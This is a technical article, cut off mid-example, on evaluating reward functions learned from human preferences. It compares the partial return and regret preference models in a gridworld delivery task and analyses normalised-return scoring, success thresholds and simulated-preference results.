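# Evaluating whether reward learned from preferences yields near-optimal behaviour

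## Preferences, learned rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number assigned after each action by a rule called the reward function. Supplying this function is easy for a game with a score, but much harder for a robot that is meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this difficulty by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it. This approach is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT.

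An agent that maximises a reward function fitted to people's choices may not do what those people wanted. The fitted function is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, and it rests on an assumption about how people choose. Either the estimate or the assumption could be wrong enough to cause this. To test for it, researchers set up a task whose correct reward function they know, hide that function from the learner, and then use it to measure how well the agent did.

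### A task, a policy and its value

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ran such experiments in a small delivery world. A van moves around a grid one cell at a time, in any of four directions. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Any other move gives −1 on white road and −2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place when the van drives over them, but a coin can at best cancel the penalty for the road. A van that tries to drive into a house or off the grid stays where it is and still receives the penalty for the surface.

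The delivery world is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task. It has a set of states (here, the van's location), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution of start states, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $r$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the basic delivery world the transitions are deterministic, so each move has one possible result. The van is equally likely to start in any cell that does not end the episode. The true reward is the $r$ that the experimenter treats as correct.

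A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects until the episode ends, and the value function gives the average return from a state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}_{r}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor shrinks rewards that come later. For a van three moves from the destination on plain white road, driving straight there returns −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 with $\gamma=1$ (no discounting) and 38.6 with $\gamma=0.9$. Discounting can also change which action is best. At $\gamma=0$, only the next reward counts, so a van two cells from the destination would do better to turn aside onto a coin. Knox and colleagues leave the delivery task undiscounted.

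An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Its value function is $V^*_r(s)$, and $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The baseline is the uniformly random policy, which picks each of the four moves with probability one quarter. It shows what a van achieves without learning, and the scoring procedure gives it a score of zero.

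### From choices to a reward function

The learner works from segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. A segment is three moves long in the delivery experiments with simulated preferences, and the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people lasted one to two seconds. A segment records where the van went and what it did, but not the reward it received. Each entry in the dataset holds two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ of equal length and a label $\mu=(\mu_1,\mu_2)$, which is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they saw no difference. Researchers leave out pairs that the person could not compare.

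To get from labels to a reward function, the learner needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person with a given reward function prefers one segment to the other. The models in this literature mostly share one form. They give each segment a score $f(\sigma)$ and feed the difference into a logistic function:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)}+e^{f(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\sigma_1)-f(\sigma_2))}}$$

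Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume that 10% of answers are random, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, whereas under the plain formula the chance of a "wrong" answer falls towards zero as the gap in scores grows.

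The learned reward $\hat r$ is the one that makes the observed labels most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid\hat r)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1\mid\hat r)\Big]$$

The loss is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the segment that the person chose. A pair adds 0.13 to the total if that probability was 0.88, and 2.13 if it was 0.12. A model that always answers 0.5 adds 0.69 per pair, which is the baseline to beat. In the delivery world, the reward is a weighted sum of six features, so only six weights have to be learned. Christiano and colleagues trained deep neural networks with the same loss.

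### Two models of how people choose

What remains open is the score $f$. The usual choice is the partial return, the sum of rewards within the segment:

$$f(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1}r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $|\sigma|$ is the number of moves. This takes no account of where the segment starts or of where it leaves the agent. Knox and colleagues proposed to score a segment by its regret instead, that is, by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones:

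$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1}\big[V^*_r(s_t)-Q^*_r(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad f(\sigma)=-\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

Each bracket is the return that one move gives up, compared with the best move available in that state. An optimal move contributes 0 and any other move contributes a positive amount. When transitions are deterministic the middle terms cancel and the sum reduces to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*_r(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+V^*_r(s_{|\sigma|})\Big)$$

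which is the value of the starting position, less what the segment earned and less the value of the position it ended in. Partial return is one of the three terms. If both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the other two terms make no difference and the models agree.

The partial return and regret models can give very different probabilities for segments that end before the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every move has a reward of −1 and two segments each last two moves, one towards the goal and one away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each a probability of 0.5. If both start $n$ moves from the goal, the best possible return is $-n$. The segment towards the goal ends $n-2$ moves away, so its regret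 is $-n-(-2-(n-2))=0$. The other ends $n+2$ moves away, so its regret is $-n-(-2-(n+2))=4$. The regret model therefore gives the segment towards the goal a probability of 0.98, and most people would presumably choose it too.

Partial return can even be higher for worse driving. In an example from the 2022 paper, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's partial return, but the first car's crash would come after the segment ends, so the first car has the higher partial return.

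The partial return and regret models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble that pays 9 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so playing safe is optimal. A segment in which the gamble wins has a partial return of 9, which beats the safe segment. Its regret is 0.5 whether it wins or loses, because regret depends on the decision rather than the outcome. The shorter formula for deterministic tasks would rate the gamble higher when it wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats that formula as a separate model, "change in expected return".

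The regret model is more demanding than partial return for both the person and the learner. The person has to recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar domain, and has to care more about the decision than about its outcome. The learner needs the optimal values under every candidate reward function, which takes a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues approximate them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) requires less of the person. Its model adds to the partial return whatever future reward the person *believes* will follow, even if that belief is wrong. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna and colleagues, 2023) avoids the computation by using the regret model to fit a policy directly, without a reward function. Partial return is still the common assumption, according to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from segment preferences.

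### Two meanings of regret

Unfortunately the literature also uses "regret" for something else. Segment regret belongs to a short stretch of behaviour, and its job is to explain a label. Policy regret belongs to a whole policy, and its job is to grade the result. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the average return of $\pi$ over the start states, measured by the true reward, the policy regret of an agent trained on $\hat r$ is

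$$J_r(\pi^*_{r})-J_r(\pi_{\hat r})$$

or what the agent loses by following the policy it got from the learned reward instead of an optimal one. If optimal driving averages 40 in some delivery task and the trained van averages 31, its policy regret is 9. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use the word in this sense. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, extend it to any two policies, provided that the second does at least as well as the first by the learned reward.

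Summing segment regret over a complete episode, then averaging over many episodes of the same policy, gives that policy's regret, as long as both calculations use the same reward function. In practice, policy regret always uses the true reward, but the learner doesn't have the true reward while it is fitting, so it computes segment regret under its current guess $\hat r$. A van can therefore have zero regret under $\hat r$ in every segment it drives and still run over sheep, which counts as regret under the true reward.

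Policy regret also depends on the scale of the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that multiplying a reward function by 10 does not change the optimal policies but turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10, so regrets from different tasks are not comparable without rescaling. In online learning, the study of agents that improve over repeated rounds, "policy regret" has a third meaning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term for a comparison between a learner's whole history and the best policy in hindsight, replayed from the start of each episode.

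### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers collect preferences to learn a reward function, which they then use to produce good behaviour. The training loss already measures how well the learned reward predicts people's choices, but accurate prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour.

In the delivery world, adding 2 to the reward for every move does not change which choices the partial return model predicts between segments of equal length, because the extra amount is the same for both and cancels. But a move on white road now earns +1, so a van that maximises the altered reward will drive around forever and never deliver anything. Similarly, raising the gamble's prize from 9 to 11 makes taking the gamble the right decision, but winning still beats playing safe and playing safe still beats losing. If people always pick the segment with the higher partial return,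 without any noise, no number of labels will reveal which of the two reward functions they have. For the regret model, Knox and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, given unlimited preferences that follow regret and cover every pair of segments. However, real datasets are finite and real people do not follow the formula exactly.

A poor fit can also be harmless. Doubling every reward makes the predicted choices more confident, possibly much too confident, but doesn't change how the van should drive. Even the wrong preference model may do no damage. If people choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it estimates the optimal advantage, $Q^*_r(s,a)-V^*_r(s)$, instead of the reward. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that the exact optimal advantage still works as a reward function. Its highest value in every state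 is 0, so the best achievable total is 0, and the agent reaches that total only by always taking optimal actions. Errors in the estimate can undermine this, for instance by giving some loop in the grid a positive total reward.

Testing the learned reward on fresh comparisons does not remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues argue that a test set shows that the reward is accurate on the kind of behaviour in the test set, but an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that behaviour, possibly into states that no comparison covered. An evaluation therefore needs to check how the agent behaves after optimising the reward.

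Checking whether the agent's behaviour is near-optimal requires a standard independent of the learned reward, because an agent trained on that reward can score well by it even when it behaves badly. The true reward provides this standard. When preferences are simulated, the experimenter uses the true reward to generate the labels and to score the finished policy, and the learner sees only the labels. Experiments with human volunteers take more setup. Knox and colleagues taught their participants the rules of the delivery world, with rewards expressed as dollar amounts, and told them that the goal was to maximise the vehicle's financial outcome, so their preferences ought to reflect a known reward function. If the learner could see that function, it would not need the preferences, and a good score would not be evidence that learning from them works.

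This design works only for tasks where someone can write down the true reward, which are the tasks that need preference learning least. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2017. When they had a reward function, they tested whether the agent earned nearly as much reward as one trained on that function directly. They had no reward function for tasks such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, so they could only publish videos and ask a person to judge the result.

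## How a learned reward is turned into a score

To compare learned rewards, Knox and colleagues score each one by the behaviour it leads to. They choose a task and its true reward, obtain preferences, and fit a learned reward to them. Next they compute the policy that is optimal under the learned reward and find its mean return under the true reward. Finally, they rescale that return so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues follow the same steps. While fitting the reward and planning, the program has the segments, the labels and the map of the grid, but not the true reward.

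### Fitting the reward without leaking the answer

To simulate preferences, Knox and colleagues generate each segment by picking a start cell and three moves at random. A preference model then uses the true reward to label each pair of segments. Noiseless labels always mark the segment with the higher score $f(\sigma)$ as preferred. Stochastic labels are drawn at random using the model's probabilities. The learner assumes the logistic formula in both cases, but it can still fit noiseless labels because larger reward weights push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Each pair appears in the dataset in both orders, so that the learner cannot favour whichever segment comes first.

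Under the partial return model, fitting then means adjusting six weights until the loss stops falling. The regret model also needs the optimal values $V^*_{\hat r}$ and $Q^*_{\hat r}$, which change with the weights. Knox and colleagues approximate them using successor features. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is a weighted sum of the features' totals. For a given policy and cell, they work out how much brick the van will cross on average, how many coins it will pass, how likely it is to end at a sheep, and so on. These totals don't depend on the weights, so they need to be calculated only once per policy. To value that policy under new weights, the learner multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results.

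The estimate of $V^*_{\hat r}$ is the best value that any policy in a stored collection achieves. In practice it is a smooth average weighted heavily towards the best value, because the fitting method needs gradients. The best stored value may be too low but never too high, since an optimal policy does at least as well as any policy in the collection. To fill the collection, Knox and colleagues drew random reward weights between −50 and 50, computed an optimal policy for each draw, and stopped after 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new. For the map they used with human participants, this gave 70 reward functions. They also removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward. Otherwise, the regret learner would have started with a truly optimal policy already in its collection.

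Some knowledge of the task still enters through tuning. Knox and colleagues chose the learning rates and the number of training rounds using simulated preferences from the same delivery map that they later used with people. Both preference models therefore had settings suited to that map, so the tuning should not much affect the comparison between them, but it may inflate their absolute scores a little.

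They also fix the reward after the end of an episode at zero. This addresses the problem, described in the previous section, that adding 2 to the reward for every move leaves the partial return model's predictions unchanged. Suppose one segment reaches the destination on its first move and the experimenters pad it with two empty moves worth 0, while the other segment has three real moves. Adding 2 to every real move raises the first partial return by 2 and the second by 6, so the labels carry some information about whether moving is good or bad in itself. Knox and colleagues call the method imperfect. It adds human knowledge that the preferences don't contain, and it assumes that people value the time after an episode at zero, which is doubtful if finishing one delivery frees the van for another.

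### Planning on the learned reward

With $\hat r$ in hand, the next job is to find the behaviour that it rewards most. Knox and colleagues use value iteration, a standard planning method for tasks with a manageable number of states. It starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each sweep it replaces the value of every state by the best total that one move can offer, counting the learned reward for the move and the current value of the state the move leads to:

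$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

A simple example is a road of four white cells in a row, with the destination at the right-hand end and the edge of the map on every other side. If the learned reward equals the true one and there is no discounting, the first sweep gives the cell beside the destination a value of 50 and the other two cells −1. The second sweep raises the middle cell to 49, because a move costing 1 now leads to a cell worth 50. The third raises the far cell to 48. Further sweeps change nothing, and the best move in every cell is to the right.

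The method fails if the learned reward makes it profitable to drive forever. With +1 for every move, the values can grow by 1 in each sweep without limit. The scoring step has a similar difficulty, since a van that never finishes has a true return of minus infinity. Knox and colleagues therefore use a discount factor of 0.999 both when they plan and when they score, even though they define the delivery task as undiscounted. An endless series of −1 rewards then adds up to

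$$-1\times(1+0.999+0.999^2+\dots)=\frac{-1}{1-0.999}=-1000$$

The discount barely changes the return of good policies, because they finish quickly. A delivery that takes ten moves on white road returns 41 without the discount and 40.6 with it. A factor closer to 1 would distort returns even less but would slow planning. At 0.999, cutting the error in a never-ending task to a hundredth of its size can take about 4,600 sweeps, and at 0.9999 it can take ten times as many.

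Small errors in the learned reward can also become large ones when it is turned into a policy. Suppose the learned reward correctly gives +50 for reaching the destination, but gives $c$ for each move on white road instead of −1. A van beside the destination can collect 50 now, or waste a move against the edge of the map and collect $c+0.999\times50=c+49.95$. If $c$ is above 0.05, it prefers to waste the move, and because it then faces the same choice again, it does so forever. At $c=0.04$ the van drives straight to the destination and behaves optimally, although the learned reward has the wrong sign for the road penalty. At $c=0.06$ it never delivers anything. This difference of 0.02 in one weight would barely change the training loss, but it reduces the true return from near 50 to −1,000.

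Exact planning makes it much easier to tell why the van does badly. The reason must be the learned reward, because the planner found the best policy for that reward (to within a small numerical error). In larger tasks, an experimenter has to train an agent by trial and error, so a low score may mean that the reward was wrong or that the training went badly. However, value iteration uses the full map, including where every move leads, so the score measures how good the reward is for a planner that knows the task perfectly.

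### What happens when actions tie

In many cells, more than one move is optimal. For example, several equally short routes lead to a destination two cells up and two to the right. Knox and colleagues evaluate a policy that picks uniformly at random among the moves that share the highest value. They call this the maximum-entropy optimal policy, where entropy is a measure of randomness. Unlike the softer policies with similar names elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it never takes a move that the learned reward ranks below the best.

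The tie rule matters most when the learned reward fails to distinguish good moves from bad ones. In the extreme case, the reward is a constant $c$. If every episode lasts exactly 20 moves, every policy earns $20c$, so every action is optimal and the van moves uniformly at random. It then scores exactly 0 on the normalised scale, which seems right because an uninformative reward should get the same score as an agent that has learned nothing.

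Other tie-breaking rules would give the constant reward odd scores. If the program took the first tied action in its list, say "up", the van would go to the top edge and stay there, so the score would depend on the order of the list. Choosing the tied actions that are best under the true reward would give a perfect score, since the optimal policy is among the tied ones, and choosing the worst would give the lowest possible score.

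In the delivery world, where episodes can end at any time, a constant reward is no longer neutral. If it is positive, the van avoids both the sheep and the destination to keep moving. If it is negative, the van heads for the nearest cell that ends the episode, which may well be a sheep. Only a constant of zero produces ties everywhere and a score of 0.

How often ties occur depends on the form of the learned reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two routes that cross the same kinds of cell in the same order have exactly equal value, whatever the weights are. A neural network would almost never give two routes exactly the same value, so the rule for ties would rarely apply.

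### From true return to a common scale

The experimenter now returns to the true reward and calculates the policy's value under it from every start cell. The mean of these values is $J_r(\pi)$ from the previous section. In a small grid, the experimenter can find the values by solving a set of linear equations instead of simulating driving.

A mean return of 32 is hard to interpret by itself. On the four-cell road, a uniformly random policy gets about this mean. It goes right a quarter of the time and takes an average of 12 moves to arrive from the nearest cell, 20 from the middle one and 24 from the far one. Its returns are 39, 31 and 27, with a mean of 32.3, compared with 49 for an optimal policy. On a large map with a distant destination, 32 might be the best mean return possible.

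To compare tasks, the experimenter places each policy between the random one and the optimal one. Writing $V_{\text{policy}}$ for $J_r(\pi)$, and likewise for the other two, the normalised return is

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

The random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, the maximum. Scores can fall below 0, because a van can do much worse than drive at random. The score equals 1 minus the ratio of the policy's regret to the random policy's regret, so a van that scores 0.9 falls short of optimal by a tenth as much as random driving does.

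Suppose that in some delivery task $V_{\text{optimal}}=40$ and $V_{\text{random}}=-100$, so that the gap between them is 140.

- A van with a mean return of 26 scores $(26+100)/140=0.9$.
- A van that never finishes and pays 1 for every move has a return of −1,000 and scores $(-1000+100)/140\approx-6.4$.
- A van that finds two neighbouring coins on white road can shuttle between them forever, because each coin cancels the penalty for the road. Its return is about 0 and it scores about 0.7 without delivering anything.

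A very negative score such as −6.4 reliably indicates that the van failed to finish, but its size depends mostly on the discount factor and the baseline. On the four-cell road, the same endless driving scores about −62, because the gap there is only 16.7. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a van that never finishes would have a return of −10,000 and would score roughly −70 in the larger task.

### A misprint in the formula

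The preprint of September 2023 by Knox and colleagues prints the formula differently, with $V_{\text{optimal}}$ alone as the denominator:

$$\frac{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{optimal}}}$$

Yet the text beside the printed formula gives optimal policies a normalised return of 1. The formula produces that value only in a task where the random policy's return is exactly zero. In the worked example, it gives the optimal policy $(40+100)/40=3.5$.

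This is almost certainly an error in the writing, not in the experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who include most of the same people, describe the same procedure and give the consistent denominator $V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{random}}$. The scores that Knox and colleagues report also fit this denominator. They describe one learned reward's 0.999 as close to the optimal performance of 1.0, which makes sense only if the scale ends at 1.

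A program that used the printed version would give seriously wrong results, though. The 0.9 threshold would fall at a return of −64, so a van that loses money on the average trip would count as near-optimal. The score can also have the wrong sign. On a 15-by-10 grid of plain white road, with a destination in one corner worth only 5, the mean optimal return is about −5.6, because most trips cost more than the delivery earns. The random policy does even worse, so the numerator for an optimal policy is positive and the denominator is negative. The best possible van would then score below zero, and worse vans would score higher.

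### What a score of 0.9 allows

Even in its correct form, the scale can give a mediocre van a high score. In the worked example, a return of 26 scores 0.9, although it is only 65% of the optimal 40. The score is high because the baseline is very low. Random driving returns 140 less than the optimum, so a shortfall of 14 lowers the score by only 0.1.

The worse the random policy, the more return a policy can lose and still get a given score. If random driving returned −400 instead of −100, the gap would be 440, and a van could lose 44 and still score 0.9. Its return would then be −4, which is worse than not driving at all. On the four-cell road, where random driving is fairly harmless, a score of 0.9 requires a return of 47.3 out of 49, or 97% of the optimum. A score of 0.9 is therefore stricter on some maps than on others, and it tends to be loose on maps with sheep and long distances.

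Averaging over start cells can hide serious failures. Suppose the van drives perfectly from 85% of the start cells but hits a sheep from the other 15%, and each collision turns a return of 40 into −50. The mean loss is $0.15\times90=13.5$, so the van scores 0.904 and counts as near-optimal. Failing to finish lowers the score much more. If the map has 90 start cells and the van circles forever from one of them, its mean return falls by $1040/90\approx11.6$ and it still scores 0.92. If it gets stuck from two, it scores 0.83 and no longer counts as near-optimal. Most people would probably rank this van above the one that hits sheep, but the true reward sets the penalty for hitting a sheep at 50, while the discount factor makes the penalty for getting stuck about 1,000.

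The score still correctly measures mean true return, and the true reward is by definition what the experimenter counts as correct. But a "near-optimal" score does not mean that the policy is safe or almost always does the right thing.

### Other ways to scale a return

The simplest alternative is the percentage of the optimal return, $100\times V_{\text{policy}}/V_{\text{optimal}}$. It needs no random baseline and is easy to understand: a van that earns 26 when the optimum is 40 scores 65%. But the percentage depends on where the zero of the reward lies. Suppose the experimenter adds a bonus of 100 at the start of every episode, whatever the van does. No policy becomes better or worse relative to any other, but 26 out of 40 becomes 126 out of 140, so the score rises to 90%. (This equals the normalised return, because the bonus has moved the random policy's return to zero.) If the experimenter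 instead charges a fee of 50, the optimal return is −10 and the van's is −24, so the van scores 240%. Percentages make sense only where zero has a natural meaning and good policies earn well above it.

Multiplying the true reward by a positive number changes neither the percentage nor the normalised return, because the factor cancels in both. The per-episode bonus also cancels in the normalised return, because it appears in all three terms. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every *move* amounts to a per-episode bonus and doesn't change the normalised return. In the delivery world, however, it changes which policies are optimal, which creates a new task, so no score can be expected to carry over.

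The score doesn't use the values of the learned reward $\hat r$ directly, so changing $\hat r$ affects the score only if it changes the policy. Doubling $\hat r$ therefore leaves the score unchanged on every scale, but adding a constant to the reward for each move may change it.

Many tasks are too large for anyone to compute an optimal policy, so experimenters need a different upper anchor. One choice is an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, which then scores 100, with random behaviour at 0:

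$$100\times\frac{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{reference}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

Using the return from training on the true reward as the reference has an advantage even when it isn't necessary. If the training algorithm reaches only 33 on the true reward when 40 is possible, a learned reward that also leads to 33 has worked as well as the true reward for that algorithm, and it scores 100. The drawback is that weak training makes the learned reward look better. With 33 as the reference, the van that earns 26 scores 95 instead of 90. A score of 100 also no longer means optimal behaviour, and the reference varies from one training run to the next.

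D4RL, a collection of tasks and recorded data for training agents without fresh trial and error, uses the same formula with a designated expert policy as the reference. For Atari video games, the usual reference is a human player's score. Policies can outperform either reference, so scores can exceed 100, as they do on some benchmarks. If a human driver averaged 12 in the worked example, the van with a return of 26 would score about 113, even though its policy earns only 65% of the optimal return.

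Theoretical work tends to use the worst policy instead of the random one. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues relate policy regret to the full range between the best and the worst achievable return, and dividing by that range gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{worst}}}$$

Scaled regret always lies between 0, for an optimal policy, and 1, for the worst one. This is convenient for proving bounds but makes results much harder to read. If the worst van circles forever on brick at −2 a move, its return is −2,000 and the range of returns is 2,040. Random driving then has a scaled regret of only 0.07, and the van earning 26 has 0.007. A single policy that nobody would deploy can therefore compress differences that matter in practice into a small part of the scale.

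The table applies each scale to the same four policies. The last two columns show whether the score stays the same when the true reward is multiplied by a positive number, and when every episode receives the same bonus.

| Scale | Optimal (40) | Return of 26 | Random (−100) | Never finishes (−1,000) | Survives rescaling | Survives a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised return | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −6.4 | yes | yes |
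| Misprinted version | 3.5 | 3.15 | 0 | −22.5 | yes | no |
| Percentage of optimal return | 100 | 65 | −250 | −2,500 | yes | no |
| Trained reference (33) = 100 | 105 | 95 | 0 | −677 | yes | yes |
| Human reference (12) = 100 | 125 | 113 | 0 | −804 | yes | yes |
| Regret scaled by worst policy (−2,000) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.51 | yes | yes |

The rows with a reference policy pass both tests only if the reference stays the same. In practice, rescaling the reward can change how well a deep reinforcement learning algorithm trains, which would move the anchor. For small grids, the normalised return is the best of these scales because both of its anchors have exact values, and its zero and one each correspond to a definite kind of behaviour.

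### Choosing a threshold

Knox and colleagues mostly report how often a method succeeds, counting a normalised return above 0.9 as near-optimal. They also report how often a policy does better than random, meaning it scores above 0. They give no reason for choosing 0.9. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the same threshold, which makes sense for comparing results. The threshold is a convention, like 0.05 for statistical significance, and does not come from the theory of Markov decision processes.

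A policy that scores below zero does worse than one that ignores the learned reward and moves at random. But scoring above zero is a very weak standard of success, as the van shuttling between two coins shows.

Two methods can look the same at one threshold and different at another, so reporting only one threshold can hide a difference between them. In the simulated experiments of Knox and colleagues, the partial return and regret models sometimes beat random driving on almost the same share of tasks, while the regret model reached 0.9 on more of them. When Knox and colleagues gave the models large enough sets of human preferences, both reached 0.9 every time, although the regret model's mean return was nearly always higher.

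The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A scores 0.85 on each of ten tasks, while method B scores 0.95 on six and −5 on the other four. At the standard threshold of 0.9, A succeeds on none of the tasks and B on six. At 0.8, A succeeds on all ten and B still on six. B therefore ranks higher at the standard threshold, even though someone about to put a van on the road would surely choose A.

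Mean scores favour A here, 0.85 to −1.43, but one van that never finishes can outweigh dozens that deliver in the mean, by an amount that depends largely on the discount factor. This is a good reason to count successes, or to limit how negative a score can get, as Knox and colleagues do before their statistical tests. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds would be safer than relying on one.

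An experimenter who knows how much loss is acceptable can also work out the threshold from that. Allowing the van to lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a positive optimal return means requiring a normalised return of at least

$$1-\varepsilon\,\frac{V_{\text{optimal}}}{V_{\text{optimal}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

For a loss of 5%, this comes to 0.986 in the worked example and 0.853 on the four-cell road. If the experimenter means to allow a 5% loss, a single threshold of 0.9 is too lenient for the first task and too strict for the second.

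## Results when preferences are simulated

Simulated preferences are the most favourable test of a preference model, because the experimenter generates the labels with a known formula and gives the learner the same one. A bad result must then come from too few labels, from something that can't be inferred from the labels, or from the fitting itself.

### One hundred random delivery tasks

Knox and colleagues generated 100 maps in the style of the delivery world. Each map is 5, 6 or 10 cells high and 3, 6, 10 or 15 cells wide, with exactly one destination and no brick. Sheep occupy 0%, 10% or 30% of the cells, roadblocks up to 80% and coins up to 20%. The reward is 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 for a destination, −5, −10 or −50 for a sheep, and −2, −5 or −10 for a roadblock. Road always gives −1 and a coin always adds 1. (The lists for destinations and sheep are swapped in the 2022 paper but correct in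 Knox and colleagues' 2023 preprint.) This sampling can produce tasks in which a van does best by never delivering. For example, if the destination is worth 0, a van on one of two neighbouring coins does best to move back and forth between them forever.

The datasets for each map contained between 3 and 3,000 pairs of random three-move segments. The partial return and regret models labelled the same pairs, with and without noise, and each model then learned from its own labels.

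This design measures how well the van would perform if people chose exactly as the model assumes. Knox and colleagues call such an analysis normative because it concerns which model one would want people to follow. It cannot show that people follow either model, and it omits influences that are missing from the formulas, such as fatigue or a misunderstanding of the rules. The two models also learn from different labels, so one may do better because its labels carry more information.

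The table gives the number of tasks, out of 100, in which the van was near-optimal.

| Preferences | Regret | Partial return | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

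Knox and colleagues do not state whether these counts come from noiseless or noisy labels, but the regret model is ahead at every dataset size in their plots for both. It leads by 10 to 14 tasks with up to 300 preferences and by 5 tasks with more. The saving in labels is more impressive, as the regret model does as well with 100 preferences as the partial return model does with 1,000. Still, only the partial return model succeeded on between 3 and 12 tasks. The regret model's drop from 97 to 95 with more data suggests that differences of a task or two mean little, but significance tests favour the regret model at most dataset sizes.

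Three labels are sometimes enough, partly because many of the maps have no sheep (about a third, if each option was equally likely). On these maps an episode can end only at the destination, so a learned reward that penalises driving will send the van there even if its other weights are wrong.

The regret model's advantage is easiest to understand on an empty map. On a 15-by-10 grid of plain road with the destination away from the edges, only about 1.7% of segments made of three random moves reach the destination. All the others have a partial return of −3, so roughly 97% of pairs are ties under the partial return model, and a tie provides no information about where the van should go. Regret still differs between a segment that approaches the destination and one that retreats from it. Coins and roadblocks break many of the ties on busier maps, but partial return labels still don't account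 for where the segment leaves the van.

### Why partial return cannot fix the length of an episode

With partial return, some information is missing however many labels the learner has. The first section gave the example of adding 2 to the reward for every move. More generally, suppose two reward functions differ by the same constant $c$ on every move. For a segment of $n$ moves,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+c\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+cn$$

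When two segments of $n$ moves each are compared, the term $cn$ cancels. The training loss is therefore the same for every value of $c$, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. Adding noise to the labels doesn't help, because their probabilities still don't depend on $c$.

When the van chooses between whole episodes, the constant cancels only if they all have the same length. An episode of $T$ moves gains $cT$, so a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

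In one possible state, a van is on plain road, 11 moves from the destination, with a sheep in the next cell. Under the true reward, delivering returns 40 and hitting the sheep returns −50.

- If the learned reward is too high by 2, delivering returns 62, but driving forever at 1 a move earns more.
- If the learned reward is too low by 10, delivering returns −70 and hitting the sheep returns −60. The van hits the sheep.

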